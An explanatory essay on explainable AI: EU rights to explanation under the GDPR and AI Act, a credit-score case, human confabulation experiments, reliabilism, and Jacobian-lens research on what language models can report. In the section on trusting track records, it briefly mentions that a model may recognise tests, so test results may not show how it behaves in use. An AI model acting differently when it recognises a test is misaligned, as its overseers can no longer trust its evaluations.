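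With the formula and her values, CK or someone she hired could have recalculated the score. A plain explanation such as "equal weighting" is easier to understand but also easier to get wrong or to fake. The word "actually" in the CJEU's standard addresses this problem in principle. If the Austrian court confirms that there were two different results, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. But CK learned of the mismatch only because she received a favorable credit score along with a refusal, a clue that most people given a false explanation won't have.

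Under the CJEU's ruling on trade secrets, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that EU law rules out Austria's provision, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Vaassen had worried that applicants would have to show, for each request, that an explanation would not expose a secret, but the company must now submit its claim for review. The reviewer can check an explanation against a secret formula. If the secret is the weights of a large neural network, the reviewer can recompute the score but may understand the reasons for it no better than the company does.

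The largest gap comes from the word "solely" in Article 22. An organisation might escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The CJEU narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. That covers CK's phone company, but probably not a custody officer who reads a forecast, thinks about it and sometimes disagrees.

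### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer. Three articles set out the Act's main transparency duties towards deployers, authorities and affected people.

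| Article | Who must inform whom | What they must provide | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | Disclosure: instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model informs authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | Disclosure: technical documentation, plus a public summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
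| 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system informs the affected person | Explanation: the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, on the wording |

The dates follow the amended timetable in *Article 113*, as reproduced by the compliance company Holistic AI. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards were late, as were the national bodies and procedures for assessing compliance, so companies faced a heavier burden than expected. As the National Law Review notes, the rules postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 include those for systems used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, where people most often demand reasons.

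The text of the Act does not settle whether people can rely on Article 86 during the delay. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, so on the wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that use high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A refused borrower who asked for an explanation in 2026 could cite the date Article 86 took effect, and the bank could reply that no system yet counted as high-risk.

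Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will fill part of the gap that the GDPR leaves. Vaassen objected that the draft Act required transparency towards the organisations using AI but gave the people affected little more than notice that an AI system was involved. In the final Act, *Article 86* gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, notes that this right covers decisions in which a person took part, which the GDPR may exclude because it refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The guide adds that the provider's instructions under Article 13 should contain what the deployer needs to explain a decision.

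The law is less clear about how much the explanation must contain. A bank might tell an applicant that a model produced a low score and that an officer refused the loan because of it. That describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but it does not help the applicant understand the score. The CJEU's reading of "meaningful information" in the GDPR suggests that courts may demand more, although that reading concerned different words in a different law.

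Article 53 applies to the makers of large language models and does not require them to explain any particular output. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, providers must also adopt a copyright policy, and the European Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules from August 2026. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but this disclosure does not have to explain how the system works.

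None of these provisions requires anyone to understand a model's internal computation. The CJEU's standard requires an explanation of how a person's data led to a result, which a company can often provide by varying the data and observing what changes. Articles 13 and 53 require documentation, and Article 86 concerns the decision more than the AI system. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. This might lead some of them to examine their models' internal workings, but they could try to meet the duty through outside testing and safeguards instead.

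This restraint is practical, because researchers can trace only part of what a large model does, and a strict duty to understand all of it would amount to a ban. But these laws do little for safety. An applicant who learns which facts led to a refusal can challenge it, while the developer may still not know how the model will behave in untested situations.

### Why deployers keep systems closed

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that writers often overstate technical opacity, because an organisation can disclose a great deal about even the least interpretable system. It can publish the objective it set for the system, the type of model it chose, a description of the training data and the system's error rate. Cofone and Strandburg are more concerned with opacity that organisations choose, which talk of black boxes can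 make seem technically unavoidable.

A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts for others but has interests of their own. An estate agent who earns a commission on each sale, for example, may prefer a quick deal to a good price. Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that make consequential decisions, public and to some extent private, as agents of the public. Such an organisation may want to hide bias, waste or a cheap design, and secrecy makes this easier. It will usually defend secrecy on other grounds, saying that disclosure would let people game the system or give away trade secrets. New York City's school officials have used both arguments to avoid telling parents how the city's admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers.

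Cofone and Strandburg think gaming is a serious danger only when four conditions hold: the system relies on imprecise proxies for what it is supposed to measure, the disclosure concerns facts that people can change, changing them is worthwhile, and the change improves a person's result without making them more deserving of it. A borrower who learns that arrears count and pays them off has become a better risk, so this is not gaming. CK could not have gamed the system through her date of birth, because she could not change it.

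The conditions would sometimes hold, and then the autonomy argument has a drawback that is missing from Vaassen's example. Suppose GOV-1 favours members of the student union because they have so far tended to make good officials. If the government publishes this, students will join to raise their scores, and membership will become a poor predictor of who makes a good official. Applicants would gain some control over their prospects, but GOV-1 would lose some of the accuracy that justified using it. The government could still publish its goals and error rates without this effect, but those would not tell a student what to do.

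The trade-secret defence is weakest for public bodies. Secrecy is meant to let innovators recover their costs before competitors copy their work, but the public has already paid for any tool a government builds itself, and the price of a commissioned tool can include the cost of development. Even a private seller may recover its investment by being first to market or through patents and copyright. In ordinary industry, competitors also take products apart to learn how they work, which limits how long a secret lasts. Cofone and Strandburg point out that outsiders may find this nearly impossible with a decision system that one organisation runs in private, so the secret can last longer than the investment justifies.

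One proposal is to start with information that creates little risk of people gaming or copying the system. An organisation would first report how often its system errs, whether the errors mostly favour or harm the people it judges, and how they are distributed across social groups. A strong imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure unless the organisation could justify the pattern. The organisation could give some of this information to an auditor or a court instead of the public. People can detect such a pattern without understanding a model's weights. Amazon, for example, discovered through testing that its machine-learning tool for screening CVs put women at a disadvantage.

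A duty to report errors by group would have let outsiders check whether HART's mistakes affected one sex more than the other, but a suspect could not have learned from those reports why a forecast was high-risk. Cofone and Strandburg are right that organisations can disclose far more than they do, but disclosure does nothing to solve the harder problems of explanation and inspection.

Some errors are also hard to count. Durham could check later records to see who had gone on to offend, but a bank does not find out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to those applicants, are therefore largely missing from its figures. Auditors would have to estimate them, for example by asking the bank to approve a random sample of the people its system would refuse.

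### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A legal right to an explanation is worth little if the explanation does not help anyone. Researchers in explainable AI have produced thousands of methods for explaining AI outputs but have rarely tested whether people benefit from them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large academic database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read all 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included a test of the method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

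The figure of 0.7% is probably too low. Suh and colleagues counted a human test only if a paper's title or abstract used one of their search phrases, and they did not read the other 18,001 papers. The search paired words such as "human" or "user" with words such as "test", "trial" or "evaluation", but not with "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". They accept that the search may have missed papers but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. However, they also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included tests with users. That review covered a different group of papers, so it can't be used to correct the estimate, but it suggests that the true share could be well above 7%.

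The result from the papers that Suh and colleagues did read is more reliable. Of the 237 on-topic papers that used the language of human testing, 109 (46%) reported no such test. Some researchers thought their method needed no test because they had designed it to be explainable. Others compared its output with labels that people had provided earlier, which shows agreement with those labels but not that anyone understood the explanation.

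Many of the tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Others tested students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system, or relied on two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic. Suh and colleagues also mention earlier research in which experts were far too confident that they understood explanation methods they had helped create.

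Researchers could better test whether an explanation helps people by giving some participants a decision with an explanation and others the same decision without one, and by including decisions they knew to be wrong. A useful explanation would lead people to challenge more of the wrong decisions without challenging more of the right ones. If it made them accept both kinds more readily, it would have increased trust and made them worse off. Asking people whether an explanation is clear can't show whether it helps them. "Equal weighting" might have done well in such a survey, since it is short and easy to understand, but it would not have helped CK discover why she could not get a phone contract.

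## The reply that people are opaque too

If a clerk rather than a computer had refused CK her phone contract, she might have learned no more about why. The clerk could have said that the application felt wrong, or could have offered a sensible reason that had played no part in the refusal. Cases like this support the equal-standard view, which holds that machines should meet the standard of transparency that applies to people, and no higher one. The argument for it has four premises:

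1. People cannot report most of the processing behind their decisions.
2. They often construct their reasons afterwards, from what seems plausible, instead of reporting what moved them.
3. Other people rely on them for serious decisions all the same, and are often right to do so.
4. If a property does not disqualify a person from making a decision, that property alone cannot disqualify a machine.

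It follows that opacity alone cannot disqualify a machine, though inaccuracy, bias or a lack of testing still could. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill attributes a stronger argument to his opponents: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so people are mistaken to want it more transparent. The version above is weaker because it allows that a machine might be so much harder to understand than a person that the difference matters.

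The claim that people cannot report most of their processing has wide support. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), calls non-conscious processing the rule in both brains and machines. People recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it. Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge* adds some of the processes involved in personality, attitudes and self-esteem.

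But recognising a face is not much like refusing a loan. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, note that a person asked for their mother's maiden name answers at once but has no idea how they found the answer. The same person will answer fluently when asked why they took a job or like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson thought it a substantial leap from ignorance about memory and perception to ignorance about judgement and choice, and they ran experiments to test whether evidence supported it.

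### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

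In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example they thought of in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had, though for some pairs far more students claimed an influence than could have been influenced.

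Nisbett and Wilson also draw on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. They all said that the twirling had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

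If people do not observe the causes of their decisions, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Bellows tested one possibility by giving women a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then estimated how each fact had affected each rating. The researchers measured the actual effects by comparing readers who had seen a fact with readers who had not. They also asked observers who had never seen the file to guess how such facts would affect their own judgements.

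The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other ratings, the readers' reports were only weakly related to the actual effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups used the same commonsense theories about what influences people. Those theories are sometimes correct, so an accurate report does not prove self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report counts as evidence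 of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation. Each correlation seems to rest on only five facts about the applicant, so a figure such as 0.14 is imprecise. The agreement between readers and observers is more convincing because it appears in all four ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they often mispredicted which influences would matter. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who said he named Tide because his mother used it may have been giving the main cause, even if he wouldn't have named it without the word pair. The experiments also don't rule out that people could report such influences, for example if someone trained them and interrupted them mid-decision.

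*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reappraisal of the stocking study, argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The argument has some merit. A shopper can know that she compared the knit and preferred the right-hand pair without knowing that its place on the table influenced her. She could discover that influence only as the researchers did, from the pattern of choices across many shoppers. Even then, nobody could tell from the pattern which shoppers were influenced, because some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway.

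### The switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people explaining choices they had not made. An experimenter showed each participant two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, sometimes the one the participant had rejected. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice.

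Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographed faces. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He slid the face that the participant had just rejected across to them and covered the chosen one with his sleeve.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened. Including everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something, the figure was still no more than 26%. Participants missed switches between quite different faces about as often as switches between similar ones, so similarity does not explain the result. Unlimited time helped, but even participants who had unlimited time and saw the less similar faces immediately noticed no more than 27% of the switches. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

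Participants defended the wrong face about as well as the right one. Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't. A listener could not have picked out the false explanations by how confident they sounded. Likewise, an official's detailed and confident account of a decision may have nothing to do with how the official reached it.

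The content of the explanations is less damning, because clear inventions were only slightly more common than clear cases of people reporting something real about their choice. In about 13% of the explanations that followed a switch, the participant mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. One man, shown a woman he had not picked, said that he would rather have approached her at a bar than the other one, and added, "I like earrings!" In about 11%, the participant mentioned something true only of the original choice. One woman, holding a photograph of a solemn face, said that she had chosen it because it was smiling. About a third of the explanations were too general to link to either face, such as praise for the shape of a face or a woman's personality.

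Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which people normally invent the reasons they give, and any claim that they report their real reasons needs an argument. The experiment does not establish this, because participants holding the wrong photograph have misleading evidence that those holding the right one do not, and may use it to reconstruct a choice they only half remember.

The same group found similarly weak evidence that people retain some information about their real choices. Twenty students chose between abstract patterns on a screen and noticed 19% of the switches. In a surprise memory test, they identified their original choice for 61% of the switched pairs and 86% of the unswitched pairs. Guessing would have given 50%. If the students were right about every pair where they had noticed the switch, they scored only about 52% on the other switched pairs.

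The same trick often works with choices that people might care about more than photographs of strangers. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tried it with consumer goods. Participants tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked participants to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about how they had rated a political statement. Many did not notice, and defended the opposite of the opinion they had expressed.

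Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited work in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued it. Research on choice blindness supplied such a programme. It does not yet show how often judges or doctors give reasons that played no part in their decisions, because no participant in these experiments had spent years learning to make the decision being tested or had to defend it to a higher court.

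### The chicken and the shovel

The most vivid evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of the point they are fixed on. After the operation, a researcher can briefly show a picture to one half without the information reaching the other.

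In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to choose related pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

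The speaking half of P.S.'s brain, the left hemisphere, had not seen the snow, so it could not have known why his left hand picked the shovel. Yet he gave a reason that fitted everything the left hemisphere could see, and showed no sign that he was guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for a person's behaviour, including behaviour that began elsewhere in the brain.

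This experiment has an advantage over the stocking study because the researchers planted the cause themselves and knew that it could not reach the part of the brain that produces speech. However, very few people have had this operation, and they had serious epilepsy before it. In a healthy brain, the two halves exchange information all the time. The case of P.S. shows that someone can sincerely invent a reason without noticing, but not how often other people do so. Dehaene and Naccache cite Gazzaniga's work and choice blindness as examples of a well-documented human tendency to form fictitious interpretations of our own mental processes.

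### When people's reports are reliable

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that critics of introspection had asked people the wrong questions at the wrong time. They argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to while they work through a problem, especially if they think aloud. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head might say "24 times 30 is 720, 24 times 6 is 144, so 864". A researcher can check this account against how long the person took and what mistakes they made. The person cannot say how they remembered that 6 times 4 is 24, because remembering it involved no intermediate thoughts.

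Asking someone afterwards why they did something is a different task, because they may have forgotten what they were thinking and the question can lead them to infer a cause. Other researchers later tested the accuracy of reports collected after a task and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task they tried. Dehaene and Naccache accept Ericsson and Simon's point that people have real introspective access, but say it is largely limited to slow, serial thinking.

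This limits how much the equal-standard view can take from psychology. A judge who works through a statute clause by clause may be able to report that reasoning accurately, particularly if she writes it down as she goes, but she may be unable to report how a defendant's face or clothes affected her. Many official decisions involve both kinds of thinking, so it is an exaggeration to say that the reasons people give are only stories. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that people are unaware of important parts of how they make many decisions, and the experiments support that claim well.

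Three experiments reported by Bonezzi et al. (2022) suggest that people nevertheless demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, says Bonezzi et al. think people wrongly believe they understand human decision-making. If so, this difference is partly a mistake.

Bonezzi et al. add that judges, recruiters and doctors have no obligation to explain how they reach their decisions. That is true of their thought process, but many courts and public bodies must give reasons, and a losing party can use those reasons in an appeal. So the human standard is a statement of reasons that other people can examine, rather than a full account of the thought process.

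### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, take this human standard as their model. They think people should have a legal right to explanation, but dispute that a good explanation must reveal the inner workings of a decision tool.

Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on Saturday night. She spent too much last week and wants to save for a house. This explains her decision well, although it mentions only her beliefs and aims. A complete account of the billions of neurons involved would be useless to her friends and to Mary herself. A judge explaining a sentence has much more to mention, such as beliefs about how to interpret the law, but Zerilli and colleagues think the explanation has the same form.

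They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three "stances" for explaining what something does. The physical stance explains it by its matter, the design stance by how its parts work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. For the small loan network, a physical explanation would describe currents in a chip, and a design explanation would set out the weights and show how they produce the score. An intentional explanation would treat the network as if it wanted to avoid bad debts and believed that people with arrears were likely to cause them. An applicant could use the intentional explanation without knowing any arithmetic.

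Everyday explanations are also selective. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants the one or two facts that led it to refuse rather than approve. Adding every minor influence would make the answer less helpful. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people should ask machines for explanations at the level of reasons, as they ask other people, and should not consider those explanations inferior for leaving out technical detail.

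In 2018, a House of Lords committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers in the same fields cannot meet a standard like this. A loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by how well an applicant is dressed, then give a respectable financial reason. If a bank keeps the loan officer and rejects a more accurate model because nobody can fully explain it, its customers may get worse decisions without getting more honest explanations.

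Zerilli and colleagues also argue that bias can be easier to correct in a machine than in a person. A person who has learned to fear an ethnic minority may keep the prejudice when shown evidence against it. If a face-recognition system fails on Asian faces because its developers trained it mostly on white ones, they can add more varied photographs to the training data. This is a fair point about known faults, but the pneumonia researchers worried more about those nobody had noticed.

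An explanation at the level of reasons also has to be true. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that utility and truth are different. An explanation like CK's "equal weighting" can be as brief and nontechnical as a human one and still be wrong. Asking for reasons instead of mechanisms makes an explanation easier to use, but someone still has to check it against what the system does.

### Trusting what works

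A separate argument for accepting opaque machines is that what matters is how well a system works, whether or not people are opaque too. In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though researchers are still unsure why it helps. In both cases, doctors had good evidence that the treatment worked.

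London also thinks that explanations can mislead doctors. A theory about how a disease works may sound convincing and still be wrong or incomplete. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. London concludes that regulators should care more about whether a system has proved accurate at a well-defined task than about whether anyone can explain it.

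The corresponding theory in philosophy is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. Under this theory, roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. The person does not have to know how the process works. For example, most people trust their eyesight without knowing any optics, and reliabilism implies that they are justified in doing so.

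Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations in 2018. They list four grounds for thinking that a simulation is reliable: checks on its code and results, tests of whether its results survive small changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Someone who holds this view can accept that nobody can follow the whole computation. But checking the code still requires looking inside the program as well as watching its outputs. Code checks help less with a neural network, because correct code can run a model that has learned something false.

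A track record has to come from a particular use, or one very like it, to justify trust in that use. It should cover the same version of the system, the same task and the same sort of people, and it must include the outcomes that matter. For the pneumonia model, accuracy under the usual care is not enough. A trial would have to compare patients whose doctors used the model with similar patients whose doctors did not, and stop if the model's advice was causing deaths.

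The record also needs to include the failures, how serious they were and whom they affected, because an average can hide a group for which the system works badly. The system's error rate also needs to be compared with the alternatives. A rate of 10% is much better than that of doctors who are wrong 20% of the time, but worse than that of a one-line rule that is wrong 5% of the time. It helps if someone who does not profit from the system collects the results and publishes all of them, as regulators expect for drug trials.

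Reliabilism faces what Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem, which is also a practical problem here. Any single prediction belongs to many classes at once. A prediction for an asthmatic patient is an output of the pneumonia model, but also an output for a patient of a certain age and for someone with asthma. The model may be very reliable across all its outputs but dangerous for patients with asthma, so it is unclear which class's reliability the doctor should use to decide whether to trust the prediction. A long record offers little protection if the people who compiled it grouped the cases in the wrong way.

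Rare failures cause more trouble because a model can pass every test and still have them. Drug trials have the same limit. A trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that harms one person in 50,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Monitoring works because regulators can learn of the first few injuries before many more people take the drug. It works much less well if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if thousands of organisations use copies of the same model and all the copies fail on the same day.

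A record of past results can also stop being relevant when conditions change. Aspirin is the same molecule every year, although the patients who take it vary. But a model's developers may retrain it, the people it is used to assess may learn how to influence it, and a hospital may buy new equipment. Knowing how a system works is especially useful then, because it can help show which changes will matter. If a hospital knows that its x-ray network relies on the word "portable", it can expect trouble when it replaces its machines. If it has only a table of past results, it may not discover the problem until patients have been misdiagnosed.

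The argument from results is weakest when a system is new. Developers may replace a language model within months, and users may give it tasks that nobody tested. If the model can recognise a test, even a long run of good results may not show how it behaves in use. A newly qualified doctor has no long record either, but hospitals have seen many new doctors and know roughly what mistakes to expect from them. Hill similarly says that human opacity is more stable and uniform than the opacity of AI.

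## How much of its own processing a language model can report

The equal-standard view treats opacity in machines as much like opacity in people. People can report some of their thinking, mostly the slow, step-by-step kind, but not the rest. A language model's processing might not divide this way. The model has learned from human writing, including people's explanations of themselves, so it could produce fluent explanations even if it could report none of its own computation. In that case, all its explanations would resemble the guesses of Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who had never seen the job applicant's file.

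In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic present evidence that models can report part of their processing. They found a small set of internal states that Claude models can put into words and use in reasoning, while much more processing runs without those states. They took their tests from a theory of human consciousness but take no position on whether a model has subjective experience.

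### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors for jobs such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. The processors also share a small workspace. When a piece of information enters it, the brain broadcasts that information to all the processors, so the person can talk about it, hold it in mind and use it for a new purpose. Pieces of information compete to get in because space is limited. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neural version of the theory, in which entry into the workspace causes "ignition", a sudden burst of activity that spreads across many brain regions about a quarter of a second after a stimulus and then sustains itself. A stimulus too weak to enter the workspace causes only brief, local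 activity.

Gurnee and colleagues took five properties to test from workspace theory, though some neuroscientists prefer other theories. A system should be able to report the information in its workspace, change it when instructed what to think about, use it for the steps of unspoken reasoning, and apply it to many different tasks. It should also do routine processing without the workspace. They searched for internal states using only reportability, then checked whether those states had the other four properties.

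### Building the Jacobian lens

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called an activation, which each layer uses and adds to. After the final layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. Activations from middle layers can't be translated into words as readily.

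Gurnee and colleagues obtained a translation by measuring how a small change in a middle activation affects later output. To illustrate this with the loan network, suppose we raise the input for steady income slightly above 1. For the applicant with an income and nothing else, only unit A is active, so the score rises at a rate of 1.4 × 1.3, or 1.82. For the applicant with an income, a guarantor and arrears, unit B is also active. Its output falls as the income input rises, which adds 2.1 × 0.8 to the rate, for a total of 3.5. The average of the two rates, 2.66, is a better guide to the input's general effect, since each rate describes only one applicant.

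An activation in a language model contains many numbers, so the researchers needed a rate for every pairing of a number in the middle layer with a number in the final layer. A table of such rates is a Jacobian. They calculated an average Jacobian for each layer:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

- ℓ is the layer, t is the position of a token in the text, and t′ is the same position or any later one.
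- h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at position t′.
- The fraction is the table of rates at which the final activation changes as the middle one changes.
- E is the average over all the positions t and t′ and over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text.
- J_ℓ is the resulting average table for layer ℓ.

The Jacobian lens uses this table to turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens:

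lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying the activation h_ℓ by J_ℓ estimates what that activation contributes to the final layer. The norm step rescales the result, as the model does before producing output. Next, W_U, the table the model uses for its final activations, turns the rescaled result into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A person can then read the highest-scoring tokens.

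A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is doing in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts picks out states that make a word more likely at some later point, if the occasion arises, so the lens's top token is often not the next one the model writes. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In both cases, the model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

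Such control is imperfect. A concept appeared less often when the instruction was to ignore it than when the instruction was to think about it, but more often than when the prompt did not mention it. People told not to think of a white bear also have trouble suppressing the thought.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly to the middle activation. It works well in the last few layers but often gives unreadable results earlier. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from its middle activations. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the drawback in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Because it is trained to predict the output, the tuned lens also picks up conclusions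 the model usually reaches later, although the aim is to read what the activation contains at that point.

### From the lens to the J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so researchers can write the same activation as a sum of these vectors in many ways. Without a further restriction, almost any activation would count as a combination of words.

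Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They can then split any activation into its closest match in the J-space and the remainder.

They chose 25 because about that many vectors were typically active above chance level in the middle layers. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, which is the basis for saying that most of the model's processing lies outside the J-space. But variance measures how much the activations vary, not how much they affect the output, so the figure does not mean that the model can report 10% of the causes of its answers.

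Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. The vectors seemed to represent the category together. When the list changed to another category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

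The J-space is also limited to a middle range of layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the token the model is about to write. The experiments below concern the layers in between.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. This alone does not prove that the model used it, since "spider" might have been a side effect of working out the answer some other way.

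At every token in the prompt, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. If an activation contained 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", they would subtract 0.8 of the "spider" vector and add 0.8 of the "ant" vector, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

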